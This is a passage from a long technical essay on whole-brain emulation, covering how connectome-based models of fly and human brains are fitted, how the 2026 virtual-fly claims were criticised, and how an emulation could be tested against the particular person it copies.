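P1 favours the real wiring even when wiring makes no difference. If the scores follow a bell curve and the modeller keeps the settings at which the real wiring scores well, the false advantage is

*bias = σ × (1 − ρ) × λ*

where *σ* is the spread of the scores and *ρ* is the correlation between the two wirings' scores. The factor *λ* is 0.8 if half of all settings pass and about 1.75 if only a tenth do. With a spread of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, the false advantage is 0.04 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. Liu confirmed the effect by labelling one shuffled network "real" and comparing it with others shuffled in the same way. The label alone produced an apparent advantage in every kind of shuffle tested.

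The most striking reversal came in the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells. Liu compared a model using the real connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons with one whose connections were shuffled among all the Kenyon cells. Each model learned 60 odours in turn, and its score was the share it still classified correctly at the end.

| Claim about the real wiring | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
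| Kenyon cell outputs help a fly remember odours | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Separate dopamine cells for reward and punishment help | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| The compass needs its layout to hold a heading (against full rewiring) | +0.72 | About +0.6 | Not tested |
| The compass needs its pattern of inhibition | +0.42 | +0.13 | Not tested |

The first claim depends on one unmeasured value, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype. With the real wiring, the model learns best when this share is low, so tuning the share until the model works gives a low value. But α′β′ cells are reportedly the most excitable subtype, which suggests that they should make up more than 18 per cent of active Kenyon cells, their share of all Kenyon cells. When Liu allowed only values above 18 per cent, the shuffled wiring did better than the real wiring.

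Recordings of Kenyon cells put the share at about 44 per cent. At that value, the model with the real wiring learned adequately in only 1 of 120 settings, while the model with shuffled wiring did so in about a third. Real flies learn smells well with their own wiring, so the fault must be in the model, which probably lacks some mechanism. Tuning the model until it worked had hidden this fault, because the tuned value was unrealistic.

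The compass result is much more robust. The real wiring held a heading in 42 per cent of 400 settings, and fully rewired circuits did so in none. Even when Liu tuned each circuit separately, the real one scored 0.88 and the rewired ones less than 0.29. The claim about inhibition also holds, but the effect looked three times as large with P1 as with P2.

Liu also used the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues to show that a network capable of working well can still perform badly when tested. Reversing the direction of every connection across the eye gives a network that should handle upside-down films as well as the original handles normal ones. With the original's settings, the reversed network had an error of 7.01, worse than the 5.77 from always reporting "no motion", because its decoder was still set up for the old orientation. Retraining for 20,000 rounds reduced the error only to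 5.60, although a solution with an error of about 5.36 was known to exist. A team whose emulation fails therefore can't assume that the scan was wrong, because the fitting may have missed values that would work.

Another of Liu's tests matters more for copying an individual. Shuffling the outputs among Kenyon cells of the same subtype made no clear difference to learning in 97 per cent of settings, so a fly with another fly's fine wiring could apparently learn new odours just as well. But the shuffle would destroy anything the fly had already learned. An emulation could therefore get a perfect score on a test of how well it learns even if it had lost all the original brain's memories.

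### Exact connections or overall statistics

If modellers can't read some connections, they could instead match statistics such as how many partners each neuron has. Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, tested how much that would preserve. Therianos ran the wiring of 2,825 neurons from a fly larva's brain as a simple network, without fitting any cell's settings, and compared it with 1,000 rewired versions. In these versions, each neuron kept its numbers of incoming and outgoing connections and its total outgoing strength, but had different partners.

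Rewiring barely changed the network's overall responsiveness. One measure, which compares the greatest amplification in a single step with the long-run amplification, was 1.325 for the real wiring, about 1.309 for the rewired versions and 2.079 for a random network. The real and rewired values are close partly because the rewiring kept each neuron's outgoing strength, which limits how much the measure can change. But the real and rewired networks also had a similar number of independent activity patterns when input reached the whole network.

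Rewiring greatly changed the route that signals took. When input entered through a few sensory neurons, activity stayed within a fifth of the cells in the real network but spread to two-thirds of them in the rewired versions. The mushroom body also had about twice as much weight in the real network's four strongest patterns of activity as in those of the rewired versions.

These properties were found in a simplified network, not measured in a living larva, but they suggest a likely danger of filling in wiring from statistics. The emulation's overall activity could look normal while signals reach the wrong cells, and checking firing rates or brain waves would not reveal the fault.

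### From fly circuits to human cortex

Like the fly's visual system, the human retina has repeated circuits and a fairly clear job. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) suggests that combining wiring with a training goal could help to explain the mammalian retina too. The cortex is less suitable, mainly because the model would be hard to run. The number of shared values would be manageable. With the 125 cell types that the Allen Institute found, one strength for each ordered pair of types and two settings for each type come to about 16,000 values. But *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that large spiking models are much harder to fit to a particular subject because of their complexity and the computation they require.

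Sparse wiring should make it easier to fit the values that were not read. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that read handwritten digits, then tried to recover each neuron's activity from the network's connections and its task. The recovered activity had a correlation of 0.85 with the true activity when 10 per cent of possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80 per cent did. Adding a rough estimate of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 in both cases. Human cortex is very sparsely connected, and a scan would supply rough strengths from synapse sizes.

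Learning creates a difficulty that these fly models mostly avoid. The visual model assumed that every column of the eye has the same wiring. In human cortex, the differences between individual synapses may hold the person's memories. Modellers can protect these differences by fitting only a shared conversion factor:

*strength = a × synapse size*

Modellers read the size from the person and fit *a* once for each pair of cell types. As with synaptic scaling, an error in *a* would not change the relative strengths of the synapses between those two types. It could still upset the balance between excitation and inhibition, so they have to check for that.

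Training each synapse separately would be far riskier. If a team adjusted trillions of synapses until the emulation talked the way the scanned woman does in recordings, the result would be closer to the language model trained on a diary.

A task for the cortex is also hard to choose, since the same areas help with conversation, planning and recognizing faces. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) studied a much simpler system, a simulation of fly walking, and removed neurons until only those needed for a task were left. When they changed the task, the two sets had only 3 of 11 neurons in common, apart from the fixed input and output cells. This suggests that an emulation fitted to one kind of behaviour could have badly wrong values in cells that matter for another.

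Early work with mouse cortex leaves open how well task training carries over. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes networks whose starting connection strengths and layout came from the MICrONS data. They did better than unconstrained networks on decision tasks. But training could change the connection strengths, and a better score doesn't show that the trained network works as the mouse's cortex did.

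Recordings from the person would be a better guide than any single task, but there will be few of them. An implant with 1,024 electrodes might record enough cells to fit a small circuit that produces a few patterns of activity. Nobody knows how many patterns a whole human brain produces in a lifetime of varied behaviour. The modellers would also have to find each recorded neuron in the scan. It makes sense to fit most shared values to tissue and recordings from many people, and to use the person's own recordings to fit how her values differ from theirs.

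The team should also keep many fitted models, as Lappalainen and colleagues did, instead of choosing the one with the best score. The remaining uncertainty probably does no harm if the models all behave alike, but another measurement may be worth making if they disagree. Liu checked 52 combinations of a claim and an unmeasured value and found only two that could reverse a conclusion, both involving the α′β′ share. Running the same analysis on animal models before a human scan could show which few quantities to add to the list of things to measure.

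## Checking that the result is that person's brain

Suppose a team has fitted twenty models to one woman's scan, and all of them talk, joke and sleep. The team still has to find out whether the models produce this behaviour through the same internal processes as a brain, and whether the brain is hers. These are separate questions, because an emulation built entirely from human averages could work as a brain without matching any particular person. The language model trained on a diary could sound like its author without containing a brain at all.

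Natural-looking behaviour answers neither question, as several virtual flies showed in 2026.

### The virtual flies of 2026

In March the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned itself and ate banana, next to a display of flickering neurons. Its chief executive then posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited result. Eon had joined the whole-brain model of Shiu and colleagues and the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, software turned events such as touching sugar into activity in the matching sensory neurons, ran the brain model, and read the activity of a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body.

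The brain model's commands amounted to "go forward", "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then moved the legs. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron should affect the body. They call the activity in the visual system somewhat "decorative", because it had little influence on what the fly did. Learning, hunger and hormones were largely missing.

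Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn such commands into steps, and that Eon simulated none of them. A short script telling the fly to groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who advised Eon, had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

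Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington soon showed that realistic walking proves little. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the group connected a simulation of the roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body, then trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The creature walked like a fly, but worms have no legs, so the walking must have come from the training. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory says the obvious control for such models is to test whether a randomly wired connectome does just as well.

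In September, Google and the Janelia Research Campus released the connectome of a male fly's central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons (Leong, 2026, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*). It includes the nerve cord that Eon's model lacked. Within days, programmers were using it to play video games. In a version of Doom described in Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026), each frame of the game stimulated sensory neurons, software converted neural activity into button presses, and damage to the player stimulated two dopamine cells. Flies have no neurons for pressing buttons, so the programmer had to invent the link between neural activity and the buttons.

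In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) objects that most of the projects whose code he could find don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The builder of the program that plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, admitted that it was overtrained on one track and failed on others, so it can't have been making much use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself by training, and Mineault says the connectome is "beside the point" in those cases.

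*Fly Rig Anatomy* (boat.horse, 2026) describes a small walking machine controlled by a webcam through a model of the male fly's connectome. The model had faults that someone watching the machine's legs would not notice. Every neuron in the model spikes, but many cells in the fly's early visual system use graded voltages instead. These cells fell silent in the model and the image got no further, so the builder used ordinary software to calculate motion from the webcam and injected the result into motion-detecting neurons deeper in the brain. About 410 cells in the circuits for smell and learning also began firing 400 times a second after any moderate stimulus and never stopped.

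### Predicting activity

Looking inside the model is more informative. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Control* (2026) describes a fly connectome trained to control a virtual body. Its sensory, central and motor neurons took on distinct roles during training. But any fly's wiring would presumably produce a similar division, and a model could show that division and still have many details wrong.

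Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that an emulation should be scored on how closely its neurons' patterns and rhythms match those of the living animal, both during a task and when the animal is doing nothing in particular. By this standard, a virtual fly that finds food faster than the original is a worse emulation.

To test this, modellers should hold back some recordings, fit the model to the rest, and see how well it predicts the ones they held back. They should hold back entire days or situations, because neighbouring moments are so alike that a model could predict the held-back ones by copying those it was fitted to.

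The score also has to allow for noise. If a neuron's responses to two showings of the same film have a correlation of 0.64, even a perfect model of its average response could reach only √0.64, or 0.8. A model that reaches 0.56 has achieved 70 per cent of what was possible. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, recommend a set of such tests, covering firing rates, the intervals between spikes and how closely neurons fire together. They also warn that time steps that are too long can make simulated neurons fire in false synchrony. Rerunning the simulation with shorter steps would expose the fault.

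### Predicting interventions

A model can predict ordinary brain activity well and still be wrong about what causes it. Suppose two brain areas, A and B, always become active together. A may drive B, or each may drive the other, and recordings of normal activity might never show which. Silencing B would distinguish the two cases, because A's activity would change only if B drives A.

Sourmpis and colleagues simulated both of these circuits, with 250 neurons in each area. Both areas responded to a stimulus on about half the trials and stayed quiet on the rest. The team then fitted two kinds of network to recordings of the circuits. In the generic kind, any neuron could excite or inhibit any other. In the biological kind, neurons fired spikes, each neuron was either excitatory or inhibitory, and inhibitory neurons connected only to neurons in their own area.

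The generic networks matched ordinary trials slightly better. But when the team silenced area B, these networks responded on every trial, although the real response rate barely changed. Across all the interventions, their predictions of the change in response rate were off by an average of 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the biological networks.

The team repeated the test with recordings from mice that had learned to lick for water when a whisker moved. Again the generic networks fitted ordinary activity better and predicted interventions worse. Their error in predicting how silencing a cortical area would change licking was 21 points, against 16 for the biological networks, a much smaller gap than in the simulation. The recordings came from 18 mice, so the test could only assess models of mouse cortex in general, not whether a model matched a particular mouse.

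When Sourmpis and colleagues removed one biological feature at a time, separating excitatory from inhibitory neurons and keeping inhibition local mattered most, while spikes made little difference. They suspect this is partly because they silenced areas by stimulating inhibitory cells, which makes it especially important to know what those cells do. Spikes might matter more for an intervention that depended on precise timing. Someone who wants to use an emulation to test drugs should therefore check that it responds correctly to drugs.

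Few interventions are acceptable in a healthy person, but doctors could record how she responds to a sedative, a night without sleep or a magnetic pulse to the cortex. If she already has electrodes in her brain for epilepsy, doctors could also use them to stimulate it. These tests must be done while she is alive, and the modellers shouldn't see the results until the emulation has made its predictions.

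### Her model against someone else's

A model that passes those tests may still be a model of people in general rather than of her. To find out, the team has to compare it with her, with another person and with an average model.

Suppose the team tests many traits and measures each in units of its typical monthly change, the tolerance set earlier for a finished emulation. Two sessions with the same woman, a month apart, then give an average squared difference of 1. Suppose also that people vary around the human average with a variance of 9. If a model keeps a fraction *k* of whatever makes woman A different from the average, its expected squared errors are

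*error against A = 1 + 9 × (1 − k)²*

*error against B = 10 + 9 × k²*

where B is an unrelated person. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between an average model and a perfect one the model has closed.

| Share of A's differences kept, *k* | Error against A | Error against B | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average model) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 10.1 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 51% |
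| 0.7 | 1.8 | 14.4 | 91% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 100% |

A model that keeps only a tenth of what makes A different still matches her better than it matches B, and better than an average model does. Both comparisons are necessary but easy to pass, so the team should also require an error close to 1. With these figures, a typical trait is wrong by 3 × (1 − *k*) months' change. Keeping that error within one month's change requires a *k* of at least two-thirds, and some traits would still be outside the limit.

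Comparing A only with B can also mislead. If A is an ordinary person and B an eccentric one, an average model might have an error of 3 against A and 17 against B. If it were labelled as A's model, it would seem to capture what is particular to her. Building a model of B as well, and testing both models on both people, would reveal the mistake. The average model should also be built from people of A's age, sex, education and native language. Otherwise A's model could beat it just by reflecting that she is elderly and speaks Portuguese.

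Animals allow a larger version of the test. Researchers could record twenty flies, scan their brains, build a model of each and use a program to match the models to the flies. Random matching would get one right on average, and five or more only about once in 270 attempts. The flies that walked between two stripes, some on a narrow path and others wandering, would be good subjects because the habit lasts and part of its physical basis is known. A fly's path width on one day correlates at about 0.75 with its path width on another, so the path width from a single run of even a perfect model would correlate with the fly's no better than that.

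The emulation should match the person, including her weaknesses. Linssen and Koene note that a dyslexic person's emulation should be dyslexic too. They also expect that being uploaded would change someone's goals and personality, which is a reason to do the first round of tests as soon as the emulation is running.

### Replacing one layer at a time

Once a model of an individual passes, the team can find out which measurements it needed by replacing one layer with type averages, leaving the others alone and rerunning all the tests. The numbers below are invented to show what the results might look like. The temperament column gives the square root of the average squared error, so an average model scores √10, or about 3.2.

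| Version of the emulation | General ability, % of her own score | Personal facts recalled, out of 200 | Temperament error, in months' change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman herself, a month later | 100 | 184 | 1.0 |
| Complete emulation | 97 | 176 | 1.2 |
| Wiring drawn by rule | 35 | 0 | Too impaired to test |
| Synapse sizes averaged | 90 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Cell state averaged | 96 | 173 | 2.1 |
| Receptor levels averaged | 96 | 175 | 2.7 |
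| Glia and set points averaged | 97 | 174 | 1.3 |
| Hormones and sleep averaged | 95 | 175 | 1.6 |
| Every layer averaged | 92 | 2 | 3.2 |

With average synapse sizes, the emulation still works as a brain but loses nearly all her memories, so a scan must read those sizes. Average receptor levels leave her memories intact but raise the temperament error to 2.7, close to the average model's 3.2. Replacing glia and set points with averages does no clear harm. The drop from 176 facts to 174 is too small to matter, because a score like this could easily vary by four or five between runs.

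The row for wiring is harder to interpret because an emulation that barely functions can't answer questions, so its score of zero doesn't show where the memories were. The version with every layer averaged works well, so wiring drawn by rule can support a working brain. The failure probably comes from combining that wiring with synapses and cells that had adapted to different wiring. The team could refit the shared values after the swap and test again. If ability recovers and the memories don't, the wiring held information that the other layers lack.

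Averages alone can break a model, as the bursting neurons showed, so the team should repeat each swap with a complete set of values from another person. Two layers may also carry the same information, in which case the model is harmed only when both are replaced. The team should therefore swap layers in pairs too, which means 15 tests for six layers.

This test would be hard to justify with a human emulation, because it would mean deliberately running damaged copies of someone who may be conscious. Linssen and Koene note that there is no agreement on the moral status of an upload, and that crude emulations could have mental disorders unknown in nature. Most of the work would have to be done on flies, fish and mice, and the results might not carry over to people. Temperament in particular could depend on different layers in a fly than in a person.

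### Reading a memory from a still map

All these tests need a running model, but Hayworth's Aspirational Neuroscience group runs a prize for reading a memory directly from a preserved brain. According to Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025), a recorded panel discussion, the group offers $100,000 to anyone who can decode a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of synaptic connections. The prize's overview document, by the Brain Preservation Foundation (2019), gives a mouse's fear of a sound as an example. The prize is meant to test whether wiring and spine sizes are enough to preserve memories, and the overview mentions the work on timing in Purkinje cells as a possible exception.

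The $100,000 prize was still on offer in December 2025, and nobody appears to have won it since. The group also gives smaller awards for progress. In May 2025 its journal club, run with Carboncopies, discussed the mouse hippocampus study by Uytiepo and colleagues. It found that learning had changed the connections of engram cells, but someone looking at a map of those connections couldn't tell what the mouse had learned.

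The panel spent some time on what "non-trivial" should mean. One speaker wanted a decoder to distinguish between different memories, and not merely detect that an animal had learned something. The panel discussed several systems:

- **Songbirds:** a zebra finch learns one song, so a decoder could try to read the number of syllables and their lengths. One theory is that a chain of neurons stores the sequence, though a panellist guessed that the map wouldn't show such a chain.
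- **The amygdala:** fear memories there are close to the senses, and researchers would need to map only a small region.
- **The hippocampus:** models of how its cells represent places give a decoder something specific to look for.

In a convincing experiment, researchers might train each of 20 mice to fear one of four tones, then have a team that doesn't know the assignments identify each mouse's tone from its preserved brain. Each identification takes two bits of information. By guessing, the team would get about five brains right on average, and 12 or more only about once in a thousand attempts. The team would first need maps of untrained mice's brains, because maps also differ for many reasons besides memory, including mapping errors.

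Success would be strong evidence that a still map contains at least that kind of memory. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the memory might be in the map in a code that nobody understands. An emulation could still recall the memory without anyone understanding the code, as long as it ran the same process that the brain used to recall it.

### Brain scans and digital twins

In people, the nearest thing to the matching test uses functional MRI. Emily Finn and colleagues (2015) scanned 126 people on two days and measured how activity in each pair of brain regions rose and fell together. A program correctly matched people's resting scans from the two days more than 90 per cent of the time. Brains evidently differ from person to person even at this coarse scale. But picking one person out of 126 takes only about seven bits of information, and a fingerprint can identify someone among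 millions without containing any of their memories. An emulation whose simulated scan matched a particular person's could still lack nearly everything that person knew.

The Stanford project described earlier will collect much more data on each volunteer, about 140 hours of imaging on average. According to The Transmitter, the team plans to collect the data over five years, using a powerful 7-tesla MRI scanner. It would be informative if a volunteer's twin predicted that volunteer's held-back scans better than another volunteer's twin did, and better than a model of the whole group did. Even then, the twin would still be a simulation in the sense used earlier.

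Digital twins can also be fitted to behaviour alone. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered a long social survey as each person. The model matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as well as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. A version given only basic facts such as age and sex scored 71 per cent, so the interviews closed about half the gap between a generic model and the person. The model did this without any information about people's brains, and the interviews had not included the survey. Even accurate answers to new questions therefore don't show that a model works like the person's brain.

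### Memories that nobody asks about

A memory test has to rule out right answers that came from somewhere other than the scanned brain. Before the scan, the woman could record 200 private facts and seal them so that the people fitting the model never see them. The test should mix questions about these facts with questions about events that never happened, because a model that guesses well will tend to invent plausible answers to those too. The team can also use the layer-replacement test. If the emulation can still name her childhood dog after the team has averaged the emulation's synapse sizes, the name may have come from the fitting.

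Even a perfect score would leave a lot untested. If the 200 facts were a random sample of her memories and the emulation got every one right, the team could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1.5 per cent of her memories were missing. If she had 50,000 memories, that could be 750. But the sample wouldn't be random, because she can list only what comes to mind. A smell might one day remind her of an afternoon she hasn't thought about in forty years. She wouldn't mention that afternoon in any interview, and an emulation that had lost it would behave exactly like her until it encountered that smell.

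Evidence for the unlisted memories must be indirect. The team can check that the scan read synapses equally well throughout the brain, and that the emulation recalls the sealed facts equally well from every period of her life. If both are true, there is no particular reason to think the unlisted memories were preserved less well than the sealed facts. If a blocked blood vessel left part of her temporal lobe badly preserved, there is reason to think so, no matter how well the emulation answers the questions.
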